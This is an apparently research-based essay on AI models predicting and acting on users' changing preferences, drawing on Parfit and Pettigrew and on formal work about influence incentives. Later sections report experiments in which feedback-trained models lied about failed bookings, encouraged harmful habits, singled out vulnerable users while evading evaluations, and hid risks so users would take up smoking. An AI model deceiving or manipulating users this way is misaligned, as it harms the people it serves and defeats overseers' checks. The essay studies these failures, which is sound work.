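Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. An early version of Park's study became known for a score of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them. But Earp and colleagues cite the 85% as the model's accuracy when they argue that predictions of medical choices can improve.

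The ratio can make a weak method look strong. With the current figures, the interview scores 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%. People themselves get 79.5% right, 20.2 points more than the most common answer, and a fairer measure might be how much of that gap a model closes. The model with both the interview and the survey closes 13.5 points, or about two-thirds.

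People's own consistency isn't a hard limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers, either. As was true for Keswani and colleagues' participants, a model that always knew someone's usual answer would be wrong less often than two of that person's answers disagree. If every question had two possible answers and a person's two answers matched 79.5% of the time, such a model would be right about 88% of the time.

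### Do predictors know when they are wrong?

An assistant that acts on a prediction needs to know how likely that prediction is to be right, and accuracy alone doesn't show this. The kidney study is one of the few to report both accuracy and confidence. When GPT-4 had seen one earlier choice, its average confidence was 75.6% and its accuracy was 75.5%. After five choices, the figures were about 79% and 80.0%.

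The close match between these averages doesn't establish that the model was well calibrated. Suppose it had been 95% confident in half of its predictions and 63% confident in the other half, but right 79% of the time in both. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but its confidence wouldn't have helped distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. An assistant that acted only on predictions with at least 90% confidence would be wrong about a fifth of the time. Grouping the predictions by stated confidence and checking each group's accuracy would show whether this happened. Cheng and colleagues say that calibration needs further work.

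Relatives don't seem to know when they are wrong. Hammami and colleagues found that family members were confident in their decisions and thought they knew the patient's preferences well, but were often poor at reproducing the patient's views. Hammami and colleagues also cite a study of African American dialysis patients in which surrogates and patients agreed about end-of-life goals only 35% of the time, and the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed. A husband's certainty about what his wife would want may therefore add little evidence about her wishes.

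### Present answers and later wants

An accurate prediction of what someone says today may be a poor prediction of what they will want next year. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what patients now want for a future illness from what they will want once they have it. It cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim as showing that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. It adds that AI may not be able to foresee these changes.

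Changes of mind could reduce accuracy considerably. Suppose a model predicts people's present answers to a yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy, and 30% of them later switch. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to who switches, it will be right about their later answers only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Its 90% confidence would then be badly overconfident for later answers, even though it was well calibrated for present ones. By the same calculation, the Swiss model's accuracy would fall from 70.6% to about 58%.

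Some preferences change while people are thinking about them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine revised at least one preference along the way. One participant cut the ratings for pain and cost trade-offs from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that CPR would be a burden that only prolonged life. An agent trained only on the first three scenarios would have learned the old ratings. Participants' lifestyle preferences were more stable.

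The simulation study comes closest to testing later wants when it compares predictions with the answers people gave two weeks afterwards. The methods kept the same order of accuracy, so the interview still helped. But two weeks is a short time, and most answers stay the same, so a model can do well on this test without predicting any changes. The preferences of the synthetic cancer and kidney patients don't change, so they can't be used to test whether a model predicts changes.

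In medicine, these predictions are hard to check because the patients whose later wishes matter most are often unable to state them. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the capacity to make decisions. Researchers would use older information to predict what these patients want, ask them shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. But the illness may have changed what a patient wants, so the answer after recovery may not show what they wanted before the illness.

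An assistant's developers could run an easier test by predicting in January what users will want in July, such as whether they will still want their gym membership, and then asking them in July. The predictions would have to be right more often than a rule that assumes everyone will still want what they want now, which would be right 70% of the time if 30% of users changed their minds.

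## When a person's wants change, which ones count?

Even a perfect prediction of what someone will want later wouldn't settle what they should do now. Some philosophers think only present aims give people reasons to act, while others think a person's wants at every time count equally. Other philosophers have more recently proposed comparing how the person would feel about each life while living it, or giving separate weights to their past, present and future wants. These views are all about what people should choose for themselves, and an assistant would need a further argument to justify choosing for them.

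Suppose the assistant now knows for certain that, in five years, the user who is leaving a well-paid job for charity work will care more about money and wish they had stayed.

### Present aims or a whole life?

According to what Parfit (1984) calls the present-aim theory, a person's desires when they choose determine what they have most reason to do. In the simplest version, they should do whatever best fulfils those desires, so the user should resign. Parfit prefers a stricter version that assumes the person knows the facts and is thinking clearly, and ignores irrational desires.

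According to the rival self-interest theory, people should do what is best for their lives as a whole. In the version that measures this by desires, a want counts the same whether the person has it now or in twenty years. If the user would be glad of the move for five years and regret it for thirty, they should probably stay. Thomas Nagel defended this kind of neutrality between times in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that if someone will have a reason to do something later, they already have a reason to prepare for it. For example, a person who will need Italian next month has a reason to start learning it today.

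Parfit objects that the self-interest theory makes reasons depend on who has a want but not on when they have it. Its supporters say that a stranger's wants needn't concern me because they aren't mine. Parfit replies that if a reason can apply to me and not to you, it can also apply to me now and not to me later. Supporters therefore need to explain why I can't also ignore wants that I have only at other times.

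Parfit's more practical objection concerns values. Nagel describes a young man who loves risk, spontaneity and strong emotions, and knows that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he would be treating his ideals as if they were tastes, and he would have to avoid signing any petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits now were large enough. Parfit argues that nobody can rationally give the same weight to values they accept and values they consider worthless.

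Parfit says that if the young man believes his older self will be wiser, and can foresee which of his opinions will change, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he thinks the change will be a corruption, he has no reason to defer to his later opinions.

The main difficulty for the present-aim theory is that it seems to excuse disastrous choices. Parfit describes a boy who knows that smoking may give him a painful early death in fifty years, but hardly cares and starts anyway. Parfit doesn't think the theory can defensibly require people to care equally about every part of their lives, because the boy will share few memories, intentions or character traits with the old man he becomes, and it isn't irrational to care less about someone so weakly connected to oneself. He concludes that great imprudence is often morally wrong rather than irrational, because people shouldn't do to their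 future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

The objection about values is weak when only tastes change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. Since the choice doesn't involve his principles, it seems obvious that his later taste should decide.

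### Wants the person has given up

If wants at all times count equally, past ones should count too. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt doubted this. He imagined a six-year-old who decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought someone planning for the boy's lifelong well-being could safely ignore this wish.

One possible explanation is that people want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still feels like it then. The boy's wish may be similar. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to help save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it. During those years, he wants Venice to survive even if he stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he loses interest.

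He has only a few years left, so his remaining desires may be weaker and briefer than the two that dominated his life: that Venice should survive and that he should be one of its saviours. A strict believer in neutrality might have to say that it is irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to pay and never will again. Few people would accept this. But if a want stops counting just because it is past, then timing matters, and it is harder to insist that future wants count as much as present ones.

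A defender of neutrality could say that a person may ignore an old desire if they have rejected the ideal behind it. Parfit thinks this is plausible, but the same reasoning also allows the charity worker to ignore a future desire that rests on an ideal they reject today.

### The Russian nobleman

People sometimes ask others to protect their present ideals from their future selves. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.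 In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when the person's judgement is impaired, as when a smoker makes a friend promise to refuse them cigarettes and then begs for one. But the nobleman is thinking clearly and has simply changed his mind.

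Parfit thinks the wife could still reasonably refuse. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this cynical landowner is a later self who can't release her from it. Parfit believes a person's survival over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character. These can weaken, so he finds it natural to describe some lives as a series of selves. He says only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

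Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the document. If the landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, and the wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if her husband's change of self is like a death, she may be his widow, and so unable to consent to anything as his wife.

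Beck's first point is a serious problem for anyone who asks an assistant to hold them to their ideals, because their later self has to live with the result. In Pettigrew's modern example, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If the retired Fernando is a different self, the present one is giving away someone else's pension. If he is the same person, it is hard to see why he can't change his mind, except that he agreed not to.

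The wife's refusal also depends on her love for the young man and loyalty to him. An assistant has no obvious equivalent, and the person it works for now is the one asking it to stop. There may be a better case for holding the gambler to the January instruction, because a strong temptation can cloud judgement as the smoker's addiction does.

### When the choice changes the wants

Sometimes what a person will want depends on what they choose. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage and prefer to be single. If they stay single, their standards will be lower and they will prefer to be married. Either way, they will wish they had chosen differently, so they can't decide by trying to avoid regret.

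Bykvist's solution is to judge each life by how much the person would like it while living it, ignoring how they would have felt about a life they never led. The table uses one of his examples. Positive numbers mean that the person likes a life, and negative numbers mean that they dislike it.

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If they lead life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If they lead life 2 | 8 | 6 |

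The person will prefer life 1 whichever life they choose. Living life 1, they would rate it at 0 and life 2 at −2. Living life 2, they would rate life 1 at 8 and life 2 at 6. But they would be indifferent to life 1 while living it, and they would like life 2. Bykvist compares the 0 with the 6 and concludes that life 2 is better for them. He argues that the some regret they would feel in life 2 doesn't change this, because the 6 measures their attitude to the whole life, including the regret.

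On this view, most of what matters is missing from the forecast that the charity worker will prefer the life they gave up. The forecast doesn't cover how much they will like charity work while doing it, or how much they would have liked the old job if they had stayed. They might enjoy the charity work while wishing they were richer, and they might have been miserable in the office.

Bykvist has applied the same idea to different periods of one life, but Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that it leaves out things people care about. Suppose a young person rates an adventurous youth at +10 and a quiet old age at −5. Once old, they rate the youth at −3 and the old age at +7. Bykvist would count only each self's rating of its own period, the 10 and the 7. But if the young person truly minds that their old age will be quiet, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when judging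 how well off they are in youth. Counting each self's ratings of both periods gives a total of 5 in youth (10 − 5) and 4 in old age (7 − 3).

Moreno thinks Bykvist's rule seems right because people often have no real opinion about how they should live at other times. Someone who loves grapes now doesn't necessarily want to be eating them at eighty. Ideals are different, because a socialist at twenty may care very much what they will do with their land at fifty. Bykvist accepts that such attitudes can affect the value of a whole life, but not how well off someone is at a particular time.

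Bykvist's rule can also favour becoming easier to please. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it allows so little self-direction. But the training would probably make her value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. The rule therefore favours the police job, whether or not Aneri wants to become more conformist. This makes it a risky rule for an assistant that can influence what its users want.

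### Weighing one's selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members disagree. The person should use their present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, and a weighted average of their different selves' utilities to judge how good it is. They should then choose the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose the outcomes are certain and only two selves matter. Resigning is worth 10 to the charity worker's present self and 3 to the later one, while staying is worth 4 and 8. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the values are:

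resigning = 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

staying = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Resigning scores higher when w, the present self's weight, is more than 5/11, or about 0.45. With equal weights, resigning scores 6.5 and staying scores 6. If the later self has a weight of 0.6, perhaps because its values will last longer, staying scores 6.4 and resigning scores 5.8. Including a past self could also change the result. If the user once cared mainly about money and would have rated resigning at 2 and staying at 8, equal weights for all three selves give 5 for resigning and about 6.7 for staying.

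These calculations assume that a point means the same thing to each self. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of the later self's numbers wouldn't change any choice that self would make alone. But resigning would then win only if w were above 5/8 instead of 5/11. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. He also acknowledges that the ranking can depend on how finely the outcomes are described, such as whether "becoming a parent" counts as one outcome or as a separate outcome for each kind of child. He proposes including every detail that any of the selves cares about.

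The weights are harder to justify. One could follow Parfit and give less weight to future selves who are less closely connected to the present one. But the present self has to choose the weights. If the user thinks their later interest in money will be a corruption, they will probably give it little weight, and the result will be close to the present-aim theory's. Anyone else who insists on a larger weight needs a reason, and the user could reject that reason without being wrong about any facts.

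### Experiences people can't assess beforehand

All these methods require some idea of what the later self will value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people sometimes can't form one. Bykvist's examples of such cases include having a child, joining a war, gaining a new sense and becoming a vampire. People can't know what such an experience is like until they have had it, and it may also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't work out how good parenthood would be for them by imagining it, and doesn't know whether to judge by what they care about now or by what they would care about as a parent.

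Paul suggests that people could instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A common reply is that they can learn from others. Pettigrew treats a person's future utility as one more unknown fact about the world. If 70% of similar people come to value parenthood at 9 and the other 30% at 2, its expected value to the later self is 6.9. Research on dialysis gives some support to learning from others, because patients' reports of their moods were a better guide to life on dialysis than healthy people's predictions.

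Paul objects that a choice made this way would be inauthentic, since the person would base one of the most important decisions of their life on other people's experiences rather than their own perspective. Sarah Moss also doubts that statistics about other parents can always give someone knowledge of how they will react themselves. These objections seem weaker when the person chooses to rely on the statistics. They can read about other parents, think about how they differ from those parents, and still make their own decision. If an assistant uses the same data to decide for them, they lose the chance to do this.

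### May someone else set the weights?

If a person is choosing badly, it doesn't follow that others may stop them. Parfit imagines a person telling a would-be rescuer that their choice is their own affair, even if it is irrational, and he agrees that this reply has some force. But he thinks people have more right to prevent serious wrongdoing than to prevent irrationality, so if great imprudence is morally wrong, others should sometimes prevent it, even by coercion.

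Even this unusually strong defence of paternalism wouldn't justify stopping the charity worker. Parfit applies it to people who do themselves great harm for no good reason. The charity worker has a good reason, and the harm is a smaller salary and some regret. Parfit also accepts the familiar objections that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that others find it harder to know what is a mistake.

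If an assistant chose the weights for someone else, it would be taking over the decision in a subtler way. With the same perfect forecast, it would conclude that the charity worker should stay if it gave their present self a weight of 0.4, and that they should resign if it used 0.5. Past behaviour, such as paying into a pension, may not reveal what weight the user would choose, because someone can save to be comfortable in old age without being willing to defer to values they reject.

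The person can set the weights, or refuse to use any. An assistant can help by describing the later self's likely view and asking the person how much it matters to them. Philosophers have said little about how far outsiders may go beyond this. Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that they have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. In a later paper, he uses his weighted approach to ask when it is legitimate to nudge someone into an experience that will change their values, since they may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed them.

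AI alignment usually aims to make systems satisfy people's preferences, so it faces the same problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change or conflict. It proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant who expected the user to regret resigning would probably say so, but wouldn't hide the resignation letter.

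This approach requires the assistant to decide only what its role allows, not which self has the better values. But people may disagree about the role for the same reasons they disagree about the selves. Some would think a good assistant keeps a promise to refuse its user's later requests, as the nobleman's wife did, while others would think it should always follow the user's current requests.

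## What happens if an assistant is built to maximise later satisfaction?

An assistant rewarded for a person's later satisfaction can raise it either by doing what the person will want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Suppose it talks the charity worker out of resigning and also chooses much of what they read. Over five years, it could show them enough about house prices and pensions that they come to care about money, as it predicted, and are grateful they stayed. The developers needn't intend this, because training that rewards satisfaction favours whatever raises it.

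### A model in which wants can change

Much of AI training relies on a mathematical model with states, actions and a reward function. The state s describes the situation, the assistant takes an action a, and the reward R(s, a, s′) scores the move to the next state, s′. The reward function normally stays fixed, but Micah Carroll and colleagues let it change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add θ (theta) for everything in a user's mind that affects the user's judgement of the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and each action can change both the situation and θ.

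The same person can then score the same action differently at different times. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The earlier Alice would give ordering the food a low score and the later Alice would give it a high one, so the developers have to decide whose score the assistant should maximise.

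In a second version of the story, training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She eats badly and is truly content, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's wants develop with how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that maximises it leads to a difference between the two. This definition includes side effects, so the incentive can exist even if the assistant has no plan to change anyone.

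### Why changing Bob pays

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an assistant can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or lets him return to normal. Bob scores these actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
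| Changed Bob | +100 | −100 |

One natural objective, real-time reward, adds up the person's ratings of each step, made at the time. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. If the assistant always shows Bob conspiracy theories, the original Bob rates the first step at −100 and the changed Bob rates every later one at +100. Over two steps, that totals 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it totals 100 against 30, so influencing Bob scores higher when there are at least three steps. Over ten, it totals 800 against 100.

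Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

One might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first step low enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that the changed Bob could then raise his own scores, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, and Pettigrew's weighted averages face the same difficulty.

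An assistant that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, but short horizons cause other problems. Clickbait earns a click now but makes readers trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore keeps choosing it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because they let a system take that loss of trust into account.

Bob's problem recurs in a more general form when the assistant plans over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible sets of wants and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the assistant can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than it ever could before, then changing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon. Even a tiny difference in average reward is enough, because the assistant has time to make up any reward it loses at first.

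### Whose judgement should count?

Final reward judges every earlier action by what the person wants at the end. It gives Bob even less protection than real-time reward, because it ignores the original Bob's objection entirely. Even with only one step, showing him conspiracy theories changes his wants so that he rates that act at +100, while doing nothing earns 10. Final reward seems sensible if people grow wiser and see their choices more clearly in hindsight.

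Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between maximising later satisfaction and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's finished answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, training can reward the model for flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

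Initial reward instead uses what the person wants at the start. Maximising it protects the original Bob and leads Alice's assistant to refuse the fast food. However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his wants, the assistant will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, since by then he may want the conspiracy theories to continue.

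An assistant that maximises initial reward can also cause a change that the person hates. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He pursues it only if the assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he loses the ambition and dislikes the life, which he rates at −10 per step. The assistant will still push him into poetry and keep him there, because that is what he initially wanted.

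Natural-shifts reward is meant to allow for growth. It judges each step by what the person would have wanted at that point if the assistant had done nothing. A teenager's assistant could therefore stop serving childish tastes when the teenager would have outgrown them anyway. This protects the original Bob but fails Derek. Without the assistant, he would never have tried poetry and would have kept his untested ambition to be a poet, which the assistant uses to justify making him one. Natural-shifts reward also doesn't reward the assistant for helping someone develop better wants than they would have reached alone.

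The strictest rule allows a policy only if, for every self the person could become (each reachable θ), the whole policy's expected total score under R_θ is at least as high as the score for doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

This rule prevents the worst results but lets the assistant do very little. Alice's assistant might be able to suggest a healthy dish that both Alices would enjoy, but it couldn't order the burger, because the earlier Alice objects. If it does nothing, Alice gets no burger unless she orders one herself, so a rule meant to respect both Alices largely gives the earlier one what she asked for.

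The table shows what the assistant does under each of the paper's eight objectives if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Keeps him writing until just before the end |
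| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the assistant may not alter how their wants develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
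| Privileged | Whichever self the designers consider correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimous | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Derek's result under final reward is the strangest. The assistant keeps him writing poetry he dislikes, then lets him stop at the last step. His ambition returns once he stops, so at the end he approves of having been a poet. His approval is sincere, but he was unhappy almost the whole time.

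Only two of the rules are sure to leave both men alone, and in these cases they do so by having the assistant do nothing. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any rule based only on these scores could block harmful influence and allow the helpful kind. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she feels energised and becomes glad of the nudges, including future ones when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule that has the trainer nudge Diana will also have the assistant turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

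Many people would treat the two cases differently, perhaps because conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Others would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone too. Both views depend on how the assistant changes someone, which the scores don't measure.

### What models learn from users' ratings

Researchers have trained language models under incentives similar to those in the imaginary examples of Bob and Derek. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model that already had safety training.

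In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar results.

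Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This made the problem hard to detect, because the model scored the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as before the training.

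Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but led it to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice.

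When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. So if training has rewarded an action for another reason, an assistant's claim that it acted for someone's later good is weak evidence that it did.

These experiments mostly show models exploiting what people already want to hear. The conversations lasted one or two turns, too short to test whether an assistant would reshape someone's wants over months. In trials with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

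One setting came closer to Bob's case. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it, and so rated the model more highly for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. It had learned to change what users did to get better ratings afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the setting was unrealistic.

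Researchers disagree about how much training on people's preferences contributes to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring ones. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at every saved stage of training in fully open models, and found that it came mainly from earlier stages, when models learn from ordinary text and example answers. Evidence about those earlier stages is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but that this didn't replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

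If most flattery comes from the earlier stages, developers can't remove it just by ignoring users' ratings. This doesn't undermine the booking experiment, though, because the model there was honest about failures until it was trained on the ratings.

### When hindsight helps

Waiting for a later judgement can also make an assistant more honest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Shoppers who rate the advice straight away haven't yet received the product, so their ratings depend on their expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. In simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily increased customers' satisfaction with the advice while their purchases got worse.

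The researchers instead simulated what happens next before asking for a rating. If a customer who needs 8K resolution buys a television on the chatbot's advice, the customer learns from the simulation whether it has 8K, then rates the chatbot. During training, a larger language model played the customer and supplied the outcomes.

They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. In the table, true value is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

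| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one.

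Hindsight works here for two reasons. First, the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulated outcome, so it gains nothing by calling a 4K television 8K. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Second, the customer's wants stay the same because the researchers assigned them, so no chatbot could persuade a participant that resolution doesn't matter.

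Bob's case lacks the second feature. The television buyer judges the purchase by the same standard as before, with better information, whereas Bob, once changed, judges by a new standard that the assistant gave him and may well be worse informed.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the earlier person would say if they knew the outcome. A buyer who knew the television lacked 8K would reject it before buying it, just as they do afterwards. The original Bob could still object even if he knew that his future self would happily read about conspiracies. Simulated hindsight might therefore protect Bob if the original Bob gave the rating, but the assistant would then be maximising initial reward and could lock in his present wants.

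This test is less useful when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer such people's preferences, using the example of a film recommender whose user is still learning which films they enjoy. It assumes that the user's true preferences are fixed and that only their knowledge of them improves. If so, later answers deserve more weight, even if the user wouldn't have believed them earlier. But a user who has discovered a love of horror films may have the same viewing history as one whose recommender has persuaded them to like horror films.

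Alice's request for fast food could also have either explanation. She may have learned that her diet makes her miserable, which she didn't know when she set the rule. Or the assistant may have soothed away a worry that she was right to have. She could be satisfied with the burger in either case.

### Can developers limit the influence?

If maximising later satisfaction encourages manipulation, a developer might instead have the assistant stick closely to what it already knows about the user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled the risk of this approach in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their simulations, each of 1,000 users has an assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values and draws the user back towards it. The values that suit the surrounding society keep shifting, and users try to adapt.

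If society shifts steadily, the single-user equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind society by 1 + α/λ. α is how strongly the assistant draws the user back, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of them. The simulations set both to 0.1 by default, which would double the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be only 20% longer than with no assistant.

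Users might not notice the problem. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but a stronger pull from the assistant doesn't widen that gap in the long run. The user and the assistant fall behind the user's surroundings together, so the assistant still seems to understand the user. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They propose that the assistant should weaken its pull and learn faster when the user is out of step with their surroundings.

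The model assumes that assistants draw people towards their past values and shows what would follow, so it isn't evidence that this happens. It also counts fitting in with society as success. By that measure, the young Russian nobleman who wanted to give his land to the peasants would be badly adapted, and his assistant would make it easier for him to become an ordinary landowner. The researchers acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral necessity, but their remedy provides no way to tell when.

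Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that assistants will inevitably influence what people want. They think the unanimous rule would often recommend inaction in practice, and propose five limits on influence instead:

- The assistant shouldn't worsen conflicts between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
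- The change in their wants should stay within a total budget, and no single step should be too large.
- Factual errors that shape their wants shouldn't grow.
- The less certain the assistant is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The second limit wouldn't protect Bob by itself, because the changed Bob endorses everything. The fourth would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false, and it would still allow the trainer to nudge Diana. The proposal can therefore separate their cases, which the scores alone could not, because it depends on how the change came about.

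The budget is less discriminating. It measures how far the person's expected wants with the assistant are from their expected wants under some baseline, then adds up that distance over time. If an assistant helps a smoker lose the desire to smoke, the smoker might use as much of the budget as Bob does. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, and suggest that an educational assistant might be compared with a human tutor. They leave the size of the budget, the choice of baseline and the way to measure distance for future research, and haven't tested the proposal.

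Those details matter in the charity worker's case. An assistant that showed her two accurate articles about pensions each week might never create a false belief or cause a large change in any one step. Only the budget for total change would catch it, and applying that budget would require knowing how much she would have cared about money after five years without the articles. A developer could measure the average effect by withholding such articles from a random group of users and comparing them with the rest, but this wouldn't show whether the charity worker would have changed anyway.

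## Does later approval justify acting against a wish now?

Later approval can be evidence that overriding someone's wish was right, but it can't justify doing so on its own. In a study across eleven European countries, 63% of psychiatric patients admitted against their will thought three months later that the admission was right. That figure doesn't show what the same people would have thought if they had stayed at home, and some of them might have been just as glad to have stayed.

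### Consent that comes afterwards

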